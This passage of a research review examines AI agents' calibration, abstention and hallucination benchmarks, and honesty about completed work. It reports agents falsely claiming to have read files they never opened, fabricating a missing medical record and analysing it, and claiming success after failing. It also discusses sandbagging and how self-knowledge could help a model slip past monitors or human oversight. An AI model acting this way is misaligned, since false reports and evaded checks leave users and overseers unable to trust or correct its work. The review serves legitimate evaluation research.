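In two of the three environments, the trained model did worse than a predictor that used only the step number and output length. Some of the model's improvement remained when these factors were removed, so it had learned to do more than count steps.

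In a second experiment, the model trained while playing ALFWorld and made several attempts at each task. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, its predictions identified which tasks it was likely to fail, but they were much worse at distinguishing failing attempts from successful ones at the same task. A developer could use these predictions to route hard tasks elsewhere, but they would be less reliable for deciding when to stop an attempt that has gone wrong.

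### Misreading signs of progress

*ResearchGym* shows that an agent can make mistakes even when it has the evidence available. Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) took five AI research papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and had agents try to beat the remaining baselines. A GPT-5 agent beat them in one of 15 runs.

In a further run, on a reinforcement learning task, the researchers gave the agent the main idea behind the paper's method. When returns (the scores the trained system earns) were near zero, the agent wrote that they "should improve substantially". Later it described its pipeline as being in a "strong state", with an average return of about 17, compared with 3,395 for the baseline. The method relied on generated training data, but the store for that data remained empty throughout the run. The agent made its optimistic statements after changing the code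 or launching a new job, before any test had shown an improvement.

An agent running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, kept waiting for a training job that had crashed. The job's log had stopped updating at 12:57, and the agent checked it at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13, finding the same timestamp and file size each time. It noticed that the timestamp hadn't changed but suggested that the output might be buffered, and it took rising memory use as a sign of progress. Another agent made the opposite mistake when it found empty logs for three jobs, concluded that they had failed, and cancelled them after 52 minutes.

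Garikaparthi and colleagues chose these cases from more than 35 runs, so the cases cannot show how often such errors occur. They also cannot show how badly calibrated the agents were, because the agents did not state probabilities. The cases do suggest why more evidence may not improve an estimate. Memory use and a running process show that something is happening, but an agent needs to compare results over time to know whether the work is succeeding.

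### Judging the finished work

In the SWE-bench Pro experiment, estimates made after the work was done, when a reviewer could inspect it, were still 34 to 55 points too high on average. They were also no better than estimates made beforehand at separating good patches from bad ones. The table gives AUROCs, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper states them.

| | Before the work | Ordinary review | Review that looks for bugs |
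|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models predicted success slightly better before the work than in an ordinary review of the finished patch, although they had less information. The intervals overlap so much that this could be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts the reviewer from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. The estimated chance of success was 45% beforehand, because the agent would need to know an exact internal name without being able to look it up. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

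To counteract this, the team told reviewers to search for bugs before giving an estimate, and overconfidence fell for all three models. A uniform drop in confidence could produce that result without improving discrimination, which requires confidence to fall more on bad patches than on good ones.

| | Fall on working patches | Fall on failing patches | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points | 1 point |
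| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points | 13 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points | 8 points |

For GPT, the prompt to look for bugs mainly made the reviewer more pessimistic, and rescaling its ordinary estimates using past outcomes worked better. For Gemini and Claude, the prompt seems to have helped the reviewer find real faults, though neither difference is statistically significant. In one case, a patch meant to add an identifier to a library catalogue's search results failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after noticing that a later step would still drop the identifier. Looking for bugs raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch.

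A second opinion from another company's model may not help much. For 87% of the tasks, the three models agreed before starting on whether success was more likely than not, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

A bias towards their own work doesn't explain the models' overconfidence either. In a test on 25 tasks, GPT gave its own patches an average 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. Both rated GPT's patches higher, which is partly justified because GPT solved more tasks in the main experiment.

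Reviewers can do better when they see the whole record of an attempt, including error messages and test output. Suvarna and colleagues had models rate 32 attempts by Qwen3.5-9B at each terminal task, then kept the attempt with the highest rating. On the easier set, choosing at random would have succeeded 42% of the time and choosing perfectly 85%. Choosing by Qwen3.5-9B's own ratings succeeded 54% of the time, and choosing by GLM-5.2's ratings 65%. Each choice was among attempts at the same task, so the reviewers could not succeed just by recognising easy tasks. Qwen3.5-9B's ratings were still very generous on some tasks. It rated 31 of its 32 attempts at one task as successes, when only one had succeeded.

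Zhang and colleagues instead gave models access to their own track record. After finishing a task, the model states its confidence. The system finds the 50 past tasks most similar in content and stated confidence, and calculates the share that succeeded. It then shows the model these tasks, asks for a new estimate, and averages that estimate with the success rate. For example, if 30 of the 50 tasks succeeded and the model's new estimate is 70%, the final confidence is 65%.

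One method estimates confidence in an agent's results using the model's record on past tasks with known outcomes. It was tested on nine sets of tasks, including SWE-bench Verified, with four models that included Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Averaged over the models, it separated successes from failures best and had the lowest calibration error on every set. The alternatives included having the agent rate its own run and having a second copy of the model reread the whole run. On agent tasks, discarding the 10% of results with the lowest confidence raised the success rate of the rest by up to 8.7 percentage points. Another model's record is a poor substitute when the two models fail on different tasks.

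## Do models decline when they are likely to fail?

A model that has some idea of its chance of success still has to decide whether to try. The confidence it needs depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so a test designer can set any confidence threshold $t$ by choosing that penalty. If a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention 0, the penalty must be $t/(1-t)$ points, which is 3 for a threshold of 75% and 9 for 90%. With no penalty, $t$ is zero and any guess is worth making.

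In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) propose printing this rule, with its threshold, in test questions. (Their example mistakenly pairs a 75% threshold with a penalty of 2, which gives a threshold of 67%.) They argue that the lack of such a penalty in most tests is a large part of why assistants state falsehoods with confidence.

### Why a calibrated model still makes things up

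Kalai and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Suppose a person's birthday appears nowhere in a model's training text. People writing about birthdays nearly always give a date and seldom say they don't know it, so a model that imitates their writing will give a date too. Without any information about this birthday, the best it can do is assign each of the 365 days a probability of 0.27%. The model is then perfectly calibrated, because each date is right 0.27% of the time, but the date it gives will almost always be wrong.

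The general result compares writing with judging. Imagine a classifier that sees a mixture of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and errors picked at random from all the plausible ones, half of each. A base model can do this job if it accepts every statement to which it gives a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of plausible errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that

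$$\text{error rate in writing}\ \ge\ 2\times(\text{error rate in judging})-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta.$$

Here $|V|$ is the number of valid statements, and $\delta$ measures miscalibration by comparing how often the model's text falls above the threshold with how often real text does.

The proof considers both kinds of mistake the classifier can make. If the classifier accepts an error, the model gave that error a probability above $1/|E|$ and will write it at least that often. If the classifier rejects a valid statement, the model gave that statement a probability of at most $1/|E|$. A calibrated model gives the statements below this threshold the same total probability as they have in real text. The valid ones can have a combined probability of at most $|V|/|E|$, so the rest must go to errors.

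Training keeps $\delta$ small for the reason Nakkiran and colleagues gave for semantic calibration. If $\delta$ were large, the model could lower its loss by scaling some of its probabilities up or down.

For facts without any pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that if 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once is an estimate of how often the next fact will be new to the model, a method that goes back to Alan Turing. The theorem subtracts a correction of $(35+6\ln N)/\sqrt N$ for $N$ training examples, so the guarantee is weaker for small training sets. With a million examples, the correction is 0.12 and the guaranteed error rate drops to about 8%.

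Models can make errors even when the question contains all the facts they need. DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly answered 2 or 3 when asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and got it right.

Kalai and colleagues dispute other writers' claim that language models will always hallucinate. Their counterexample is a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" for everything else. It never makes an error, though it is a terrible model of ordinary text. The example shows that hallucination is not logically inevitable, but the program's designers gave it a list of what it knows. A language model has to infer what it knows from internal signals that are only partly reliable and, as Nguyen and colleagues found, partly lost before the model decides whether to answer.

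### Does grading teach models to guess?

Post-training could teach a base model to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this because they score an abstention zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model that abstains when unsure will therefore rank below an otherwise identical model that guesses. Kalai and colleagues checked ten popular benchmarks and found that nine grade answers only as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale that may still put "I don't know" below a fair answer containing errors. The researchers doubt that more specialised hallucination tests would help while the main tests reward guessing, and would rather change how those tests are scored.

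The arithmetic is indisputable, but whether it explains why models guess is less clear. Developers can train models with different rewards from the ones benchmarks use, and base models guess people's birthdays without ever having been trained for a test score.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, provide more direct evidence. They trained two versions of three small models, the largest with 14 billion parameters. One version received a point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, while the other was penalised for errors. They then tested both versions on two sets of factual questions, with errors penalised. The version trained with the penalty scored higher in all six comparisons, by 0.13 to 0.45 points per question. Rewards without a penalty therefore produce models that answer too often. But only one of the six scores from models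 trained with the penalty was above zero, the score for declining every question.

In their main experiment, they tested several remedies on Qwen3-14B. They used an equivalent scoring rule, in which a right answer scores $1-t$, a wrong one $-t$ and an abstention 0. The table shows results averaged over thresholds ($t$) of 65% and 85%. NQ-Open consists of questions people typed into a search engine.

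| | TriviaQA: answered | TriviaQA: wrong, of those answered | TriviaQA: score | NQ-Open: answered | NQ-Open: wrong, of those answered | NQ-Open: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold stated in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | 57.1% | 74.1% | −0.279 |
| Best of four reinforcement learning variants | 27.6% | 22.1% | 0.009 | 10.0% | 48.5% | −0.023 |
| Filter using calibrated P(True) | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 | 10.7% | 63.6% | −0.031 |
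| Filter using a trained judge | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.043 | 9.5% | 43.0% | −0.012 |
| Always declining | 0% | – | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

Simply stating the threshold worked badly. The model answered most of the trivia questions and got 43% of its answers wrong, though even the lower threshold allows at most 35%. Wang, Zhou and colleagues similarly found that much larger penalties hardly changed how often models abstained.

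Reinforcement learning made the model far more cautious, but changing the stated threshold had little effect. In two variants for which Terven and colleagues report the change, the share of trivia questions answered fell by only about two percentage points when the threshold rose from 65% to 85%. This may be partly because the training method compares eight replies to the same question and uses only the differences between their rewards. If all eight replies attempt an answer, the rule subtracts $t$ from every reward, so the differences stay the same and the penalty has no effect. The model has to abstain sometimes before it can learn when abstaining earns a higher reward.

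The trained judge was a separate copy of the model that had learned from 8,000 marked answers to estimate whether a proposed answer was right. On TriviaQA it accepted more answers than the P(True) filter did, with fewer errors among them. On NQ-Open it also ranked answers much better than P(True), with an AUROC of 0.787 against 0.648, but it still scored below zero. Terven and colleagues had fitted its probabilities to trivia questions, and they were too high for NQ-Open. Damani and colleagues saw the same loss of calibration on unfamiliar questions.

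The scores depend somewhat on strict grading. Of the 150 responses reviewed, automatic matching had marked 40 wrong that the reviewer judged right. After these corrections, the judge's score on NQ-Open rose to −0.004, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The experiment also covers just one model, with its extended reasoning off. Still, it exposes a gap in the argument from grading, since a penalty gives a model an incentive to decline when it is likely to be wrong, but not a way to identify those cases.

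### A benchmark that penalises wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test with such a penalty, built at the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Its original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in areas such as law, health, business and software. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, and each has a short, exact answer. Models are told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, and they answer from memory, without search. Another model marks each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

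If $c$, $p$, $i$ and $a$ are the numbers of responses in those four groups, the benchmark's main score, the Omniscience Index, is

$$\mathrm{OI}=100\times\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a},$$

which runs from −100 to 100. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the responses that were not correct:

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}.$$

A model that answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, gets 30 wrong and declines the other 30 has an index of $40-30=10$ and a hallucination rate of $30/60$, or 50%. If it instead guessed at the 30 questions it declined and got six right, its accuracy would rise from 40% to 46%, so it would rank higher on an ordinary benchmark. However, its index would fall to $46-54=-8$, and its hallucination rate would rise to 100%.

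The index is a better guide than accuracy to how far a user can rely on a model, but it does not isolate self-knowledge. A model could also get 40 questions right, get 30 wrong and decline 30 if it declined at random and would have got 57 of the 100 right by trying them all. Its refusals would be unrelated to which questions it would fail, and answering everything would raise its index from 10 to about 14. To find out whether a model declines the questions it would fail, researchers would have to make it answer them.

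The hallucination rate can also rise when a model answers more questions correctly. If the model in the example correctly answered ten of the questions it had declined, its rate would rise from 50% to 60%, because it would still have 30 wrong answers but only 50 responses that weren't correct, instead of 60. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly every question.

With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident, but the instructions don't include this threshold. Kalai and colleagues warn against leaving it out, because a model that declines at 60% confidence may be following the instructions sensibly and still score lower than one that guesses the threshold the designers intended.

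In November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. The table shows four of the 36. The share of wrong answers is calculated from each model's published accuracy and hallucination rate, except for Claude 4.1 Opus, where it is calculated from accuracy and index.

| November 2025 | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | about 49% | 4.8 |
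| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 64% | about 0 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 26% | about −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | about −10 |

GPT-5 knew more than twice as many answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku but had a lower index because it answered so many of the rest wrongly. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model refusing every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. They suggest a later version could halve the penalty, which would lower the threshold for answering to 33% and make guessing more attractive again.

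The company has since revised the questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, omits those that had become too easy and adds some new ones. Its scores are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. The results page for Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, launched in October 2026, ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. As in the first version, the most accurate model does not have the lowest hallucination rate. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, while Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 11%.

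From these figures one can work out roughly how the leaders behave.

| October 2026, approximate | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 18 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | −130 |

Claude Fable 5.1 gave a wrong answer to about two-thirds of the questions it didn't get right. It is still the better choice when the penalty for a mistake is less than about half the value of a right answer, because it knows more. If mistakes are heavily penalized, Gemini 4 Carbon is much better. The last column assumes that neither model would become more cautious if it knew that an error would lose nine points, and nobody has reported testing them that way.

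Artificial Analysis also counts the benchmark towards its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. This partly does what Kalai and colleagues asked for. But the ranking also includes HLE-Diamond, a set of very hard expert questions on which abstaining still earns no points.

### Contracts that can lose money

A benchmark score can't show why a model declined. In their contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues recorded a model's estimate of its chance of success alongside each decision, and let the model learn from the results.

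The model played a software contractor who received nine offers in a row. Each offer was a Python task that paid a dollar for correct code and cost a dollar for code that failed. The model replied with its chance of success and a yes or no. If it accepted, it wrote the code and then received the result. Earlier offers, replies and results stayed in the conversation, and the model was instructed to treat earlier failures as a sign of overconfidence. Reasoning was off, as in the team's single-step test.

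The tasks came from two pools, 271 that all the models first tested had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. The team built one sequence for each of the $2^9=512$ possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so at every position half the offers were solvable. (For GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out later, it swapped out the tasks that didn't fit.) If a model accepts a share $a_s$ of the solvable tasks and $a_u$ of the unsolvable ones, its expected profit per offer is

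$$\tfrac12\,(a_s-a_u)\ \text{dollars}.$$

A model that accepts every offer or declines every offer earns nothing on average. One that judged every offer correctly would earn 50 cents per offer, or $4.50 over the sequence.

The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more at the end of a sequence than at the start. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became more selective, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half the time, which was the right proportion. GPT-4.1 kept accepting at nearly the same rate and earned about nothing throughout. Claude Opus 4 learned less than any of the Sonnet models. After eight offers, about half of them unsolvable, every model still estimated its average chance of success at more than 50%.

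Discrimination improved only slightly in most of the models that became more profitable, and not at all in Claude Sonnet 3.5. A model can earn more without discriminating better if it already ranked tasks usefully but failed to act on the ranking. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the unsolvable ones, and 80% confidence to all the others. If it accepts anything above 50%, it accepts every offer and breaks even. If it learns from its failures to accept only above 90%, it earns $\tfrac12(0.7-0.3)$, or 20 cents per offer, although its AUROC is 0.70 in both cases.

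To test whether the decisions were sensible given the estimates, Barkan and colleagues checked whether each model accepted an offer exactly when its estimate was above some threshold, which could depend on how much money the model had. Such a threshold predicted nearly all the decisions, which is part of their case that the models were approximately rational.

The evidence for a consistent threshold is good, though the format may have helped, since each model wrote its estimate and its decision in the same line. The claim of rationality is weaker. The team worked out how much each model valued money from the point at which it was indifferent between accepting and declining. If $p_T$ is the threshold and $u(w)$ the value of having $w$ dollars, then

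$$p_T\,[u(w+1)-u(w)]=(1-p_T)\,[u(w)-u(w-1)].$$

They treat the fact that $u$ always rises with $w$ as a sign of rationality, but this result was almost guaranteed. Once one step is positive, this equation implies that every other step is positive too, whatever threshold between 0 and 100% a model uses.

The same calculation makes every model look averse to risk, because the thresholds were above 50%. At a threshold of 80%, a model would value gaining a dollar only a quarter as much as keeping one it already had. The models may instead have discounted their own estimates. A model that has said 80% and failed half the time has good reason to want more than 80% before it accepts again, even if it cares equally about gains and losses. The experiment can't separate these explanations. If the second is right, the models had learned something about their reliability that their stated confidence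 didn't show.

The choice of tasks also limits what the results show about self-knowledge. Every model could solve the tasks in one pool and none could solve those in the other, so a model needed only a sense of which tasks are hard in general to decide which to attempt. It would probably be harder for a model to decide whether to attempt tasks that it can solve and others can't, or the reverse.

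### Showing a model its own record

Wang tested a more direct way to reach the same goal in *MIRROR*, the benchmark on which models were also overconfident about tasks that combine skills. Wang told models where they were weak instead of letting them fail. Each of 597 tasks had two parts that required different skills. A model could do a part itself or hand it over, for example to a tool or a person. Wang measured confident failures, the share of parts in a model's weaker areas that it did itself and got wrong.

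Models worked under four conditions: with no information about themselves, with their own scores from earlier tests, with the scores and an instruction to act on them, and with an outside program that used the scores to decide which parts of a task the model could do alone. Averaged over 16 models, the confident failure rate was 60% with no information and 14% with the outside program. Showing models their scores did not reduce the rate significantly.

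Wang concludes that models know something about their limits but don't act on it, and that outside control is the safer remedy. The first conclusion fits the finding that Qwen3-14B mostly ignored the stated thresholds. But the drop to 14% is little evidence about the models, because a program that takes work in weak areas away from a model prevents failures there by construction. Taking away all such work would bring the rate to zero. The measure also doesn't count the parts that a model would have got right if the program had let it try. A score that gave credit for correct work, as the contracts did, would show whether the program chose well or just took away a lot of work.

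The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. Elsewhere it reports a 62% fall in failures instead of 76%, from 562 per 1,000 tasks without control to 214 with it.

The results of *MIRROR* and the contract experiment seem to conflict on whether a model can use its own record, but the two studies tested different models. Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned most clearly in the contract experiment, and *MIRROR* included neither. The studies also used different records. *MIRROR* gave models a score for a whole area, such as spatial reasoning, which doesn't show which spatial task a model will fail. In the contract experiment, a model saw the task it accepted, the code it wrote and the dollar it lost. Giving the same models both kinds of record would show which difference matters.

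### Plans in which one failure is costly

An assistant is more reliable if it can decline tasks it is likely to fail. Barkan and colleagues point out that the same ability would make a harmful system more dangerous. Some harmful plans depend on not getting caught, whether a person directs the model or the model pursues its own aims. If a failed action would expose the plan, the model has to know in advance which actions will fail.

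A simple calculation shows how much this matters. If each action succeeds with probability $p$ and the first failure ends the plan, the average number of successes before that failure is

$$\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

When one failure ends a plan, an agent that tries every action and succeeds half the time averages one success before failing. If it could pick out actions with a 90% chance of success, it would average nine, without being any better at carrying out a given action. An agent with poor discrimination can't tell which actions those are, and an overconfident agent acts when it should wait. Barkan and colleagues therefore see weak self-knowledge as a limit on what current models could do in such plans, including attempts to get around human oversight or acquire resources. They add that calibration could improve quickly in later models, which would remove the limit.

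The contract results suggest that experience can weaken this limit sooner, since some models made better decisions after a few failures without further training. But an agent can only learn this way if it survives its failures, so experience would help much more with plans the agent can practice at little risk than with plans where the first mistake would get it caught.

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability on a test, also depends on self-knowledge. Suppose a model's target is 40 correct answers out of 100. It estimates that it has an 80% chance of getting each question right, so it tries 50 and fails the rest on purpose. If its real chance is 60%, it will score about 30. Barkan and colleagues expect current models to miss their targets by enough that evaluators would probably notice the low scores.

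Fixing one of these limits would not fix the other. To hit a target score, a model only needs an accurate estimate of its average success rate, which it could correct using a record of past results. Picking out the few actions that are safe to attempt requires discrimination, which barely improved over nine contracts and can't be gained by rescaling the model's estimates. All of this evidence comes from ordinary Python tasks with reasoning turned off. Barkan and colleagues propose repeating the measurements on tests in which a model tries to get harmful code past a monitor, where its estimates of success would bear directly on the risk.

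## Do agents report truthfully what they have completed?

An agent that has failed a task, or done only part of it, can still say so. Users depend on this because many read only the final report, and a long job can involve hundreds of actions that nobody watches. A report can be false because the agent misjudged its work, as coding agents often do when they review their own patches. An agent may write "the bug is fixed" when it had no way to know that its patch would fail a test. A report can also contain an overclaim, which describes work that the agent's own record shows it did not do, such as reading a file it never opened.

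### Five file reviews

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a test of agents' claims about what they have completed. An agent reviews a folder of files that contains planted defects, then writes a short brief that includes how it scoped the review.

| Task | Files | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
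| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Check of mathematical proofs before sign-off | 240 | 3 |
| Planning brief from a software team's backlog | 519 | 3 |

Nothing stopped the agents from finishing, since the tools worked and each folder fit into the context window (the text a model can take in at once) of every proprietary model. Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' command-line programs, such as Claude Code and Codex, and four open models ran in Claude Code. Each model did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code. This left 1,140 runs.

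A program checked the record of tool calls to see which files had reached the agent. In 774 runs (67.9%), at least one file had not. A second model then sorted the reports from those runs by whether the agent admitted the gap, left it out, or falsely claimed a complete review.

| | Runs that missed a file | Of those, admitted it | Left it out | Claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75% | 17% | 19% | 64% |
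| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78% | 4% | 40% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 82% | 10% | 56% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 100% | 15% | 30% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 60% | 33% | 8% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 67% | 15% | 22% | 63% |
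| Qwen3.8-27B | 57% | 18% | 9% | 74% |

Smyth and colleagues call the last two groups misleading. Together they make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, and explicit false claims alone make up 52.8%. Grok 4.6 seldom made a false claim but usually didn't mention the gap, whereas Claude Opus 5 always described its coverage but did so falsely more than half the time.

Some agents claimed to have read material they had never opened. In one run, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of 240 proofs and reported that it had read all 240 in full. Claude Opus 5 opened 175 of the 221 files in the payments service and told the user it had read every one, "not a sample". Other reports misled by omission. GPT-5.6 Terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", which was true, but compiling a file does not show its contents to the model, and it had never opened 85 of them. In another run, Claude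 Opus 5 reported honestly that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and it named 113 unread ones as the main gap.

The rates apply to demanding reviews and shouldn't be assumed to hold for ordinary work. The team used large folders with evidence spread across many files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. It also refined the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have made the tasks harder for Anthropic's models.

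### What the coverage rule and the judge can miss

The coverage rule is deliberately lenient. A file counts as touched once the agent has seen one line that appears in no other file, even if that line came from a search. An agent that says it skimmed or searched the files is therefore unlikely to be falsely accused.

A run counts as complete if the agent saw some part of every file, so some false claims are missed. In one such run, GPT-5.6 Sol saw part of all 240 proofs but only 57% of the lines, and reported that it had read them all and checked their steps. Agents saw part of every file in 366 runs, but every line in only about 220 (19.3% of all runs). So around 40% of the runs counted as complete had skipped some of the text, and any claims in those runs to have read everything in full were not counted as false.

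The rule is less useful for omissions. An agent can sensibly review a big folder by searching it for risky code, and whether it misleads anyone by not mentioning the files it didn't open depends on what the reader assumed. The 52.8% figure is therefore more reliable than the 80.4% figure.

Claude Opus 4.8 sorted the reports. It saw the agent's report and the list of touched files, but not the full record. When the team had it judge each of the 774 reports eight times, all eight verdicts agreed for 91.1% of them. Most disagreements were about whether a report had made a false claim or just failed to mention the gap. This shows that the judge is consistent, but not that it is accurate, since it could misread the same phrase in the same way every time.

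The planted defects show what a user loses.

| What the report did | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent had touched every file | 32.4% |
| Left the gap out | 42.0% |
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 58.2% |
| Admitted the gap | 76.8% |

Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that had touched every file. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects whose evidence they had seen in full and 1.8% of the others, so the difference came from how much they read rather than from the false claim itself. The agents that admitted a gap missed the most, partly because many of them were reviewing the proofs, where the defects were hard to spot. But their users knew to look again, unlike the users of agents that falsely claimed a complete review.

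### When other agents do part of the reading

An agent can hand part of its work to subagents, further copies of a model that report back to it. Smyth and colleagues ran six Claude and GPT models on the same tasks another 1,200 times, forbidding subagents in half the runs and requiring them in the other half.

| | Subagents forbidden | Subagents required |
|---|---|---|
| Files touched, on average | 86.9% | 97.3% |
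| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Runs that missed a file | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Of those, claimed a complete review | 60.5% | 50.3% |
| Of those, left the gap out | 20.2% | 43.5% |
| Misleading reports, as a share of all runs | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The team concludes that delegating to subagents improves coverage but not honesty. However, requiring delegation cut the number of misleading reports a user would receive by a third, because fewer reviews were incomplete. The rate of misleading reports rose among the remaining incomplete reviews, but this is hard to interpret because requiring subagents changed which reviews were incomplete, and Claude Opus 5 had only six left.

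Delegation can also leave the main agent unaware of gaps in coverage. The coverage measure counts everything that the main agent and its subagents read, but the main agent may see only the subagents' summaries. If a subagent skips a file and doesn't mention it, nothing in the main agent's context contradicts a claim of full coverage. The whole increase came from reports that left the gap out, as one would expect if the main agents were often unaware of it. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them.

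Delegation can't explain most of the results in the main experiment, because Claude Opus 5, the three GPT-5.6 models and Gemini 3.1 Pro never delegated there, and between 59% and 96% of their incomplete reviews were still misleading.

### Other ways to catch a false claim

Researchers can also make a task impossible, so that any report of success must be false. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents with broken tools and missing files. In some runs, the log contains a line such as "Dose found: None", followed by a confident answer that no source could support. In the worst cases, the agent wrote the missing document itself, such as a medical record, saved it under the name of the file it should have downloaded, and analysed it as if it were real. The team picked these runs as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

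A third method compares the agent's claim with the final state of its environment. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) does this on AppWorld, where agents carry out errands in simulated personal apps and a program checks the resulting database. Among agent designs that signal completion explicitly, 75.8% of failures ended with that signal. This figure includes honest mistakes. It may also include agents that signaled completion only to stop, because the signal on AppWorld is a database entry rather than a message to a user.

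*Done, But Not Sure* (2026) raises the same problem for agents that act in simulated physical settings. Many reported success after making no progress. They may have misjudged the situation or reported success as a default way to end the task, and the test could not distinguish between these explanations. Some models failed to report success when they did reach the goal, as InternVL3.5-38B did in 201 of 399 such episodes.

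How often agents falsely claim success varies widely between tests. In *CodeActionBench* (2026), agents write code to control a robot, then state whether they succeeded. OpenAI's Astra falsely claimed success on 3 of its 20 failed attempts and correctly reported failure on 14. Claude Opus made false claims on 13 of 38 failures in one set-up and 11 of 41 in another. In *RUIBench* (2026), another robot test, Claude Code claimed completion at the end of 82.1% of its failed episodes, and Codex did so in 70.9%. The two tests used different tasks and models, so no single figure describes how often agents make false claims.

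### Reports from real work

All of these are tests that researchers set, whereas *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions. A language model read each session and extracted the episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of those episodes. The figure is not a share of all sessions, and it excludes false claims that the developer failed to notice.

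Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, avoided this problem by sampling at random. They compared 435 reports from real sessions with the agents' records and found that 162 (37.24%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. The error rates they give for their claim-checking program imply that only about a fifth of the 2,356 individual claims it was tested on were unfaithful.

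To find out what goes wrong, the team also classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then withdrawn or corrected.

| Kind of false or unsupported claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Work or information credited to the wrong thing | 8.3% |

In a typical case of overstated success, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done". But it had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about had not changed. Another agent added calls to create missing database tables and said the tables would now exist. But its routine discarded every command because each block began with a comment, so the user got the same errors after restarting. In both cases the agent had done real work, and the record of that work looked like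 evidence of success.

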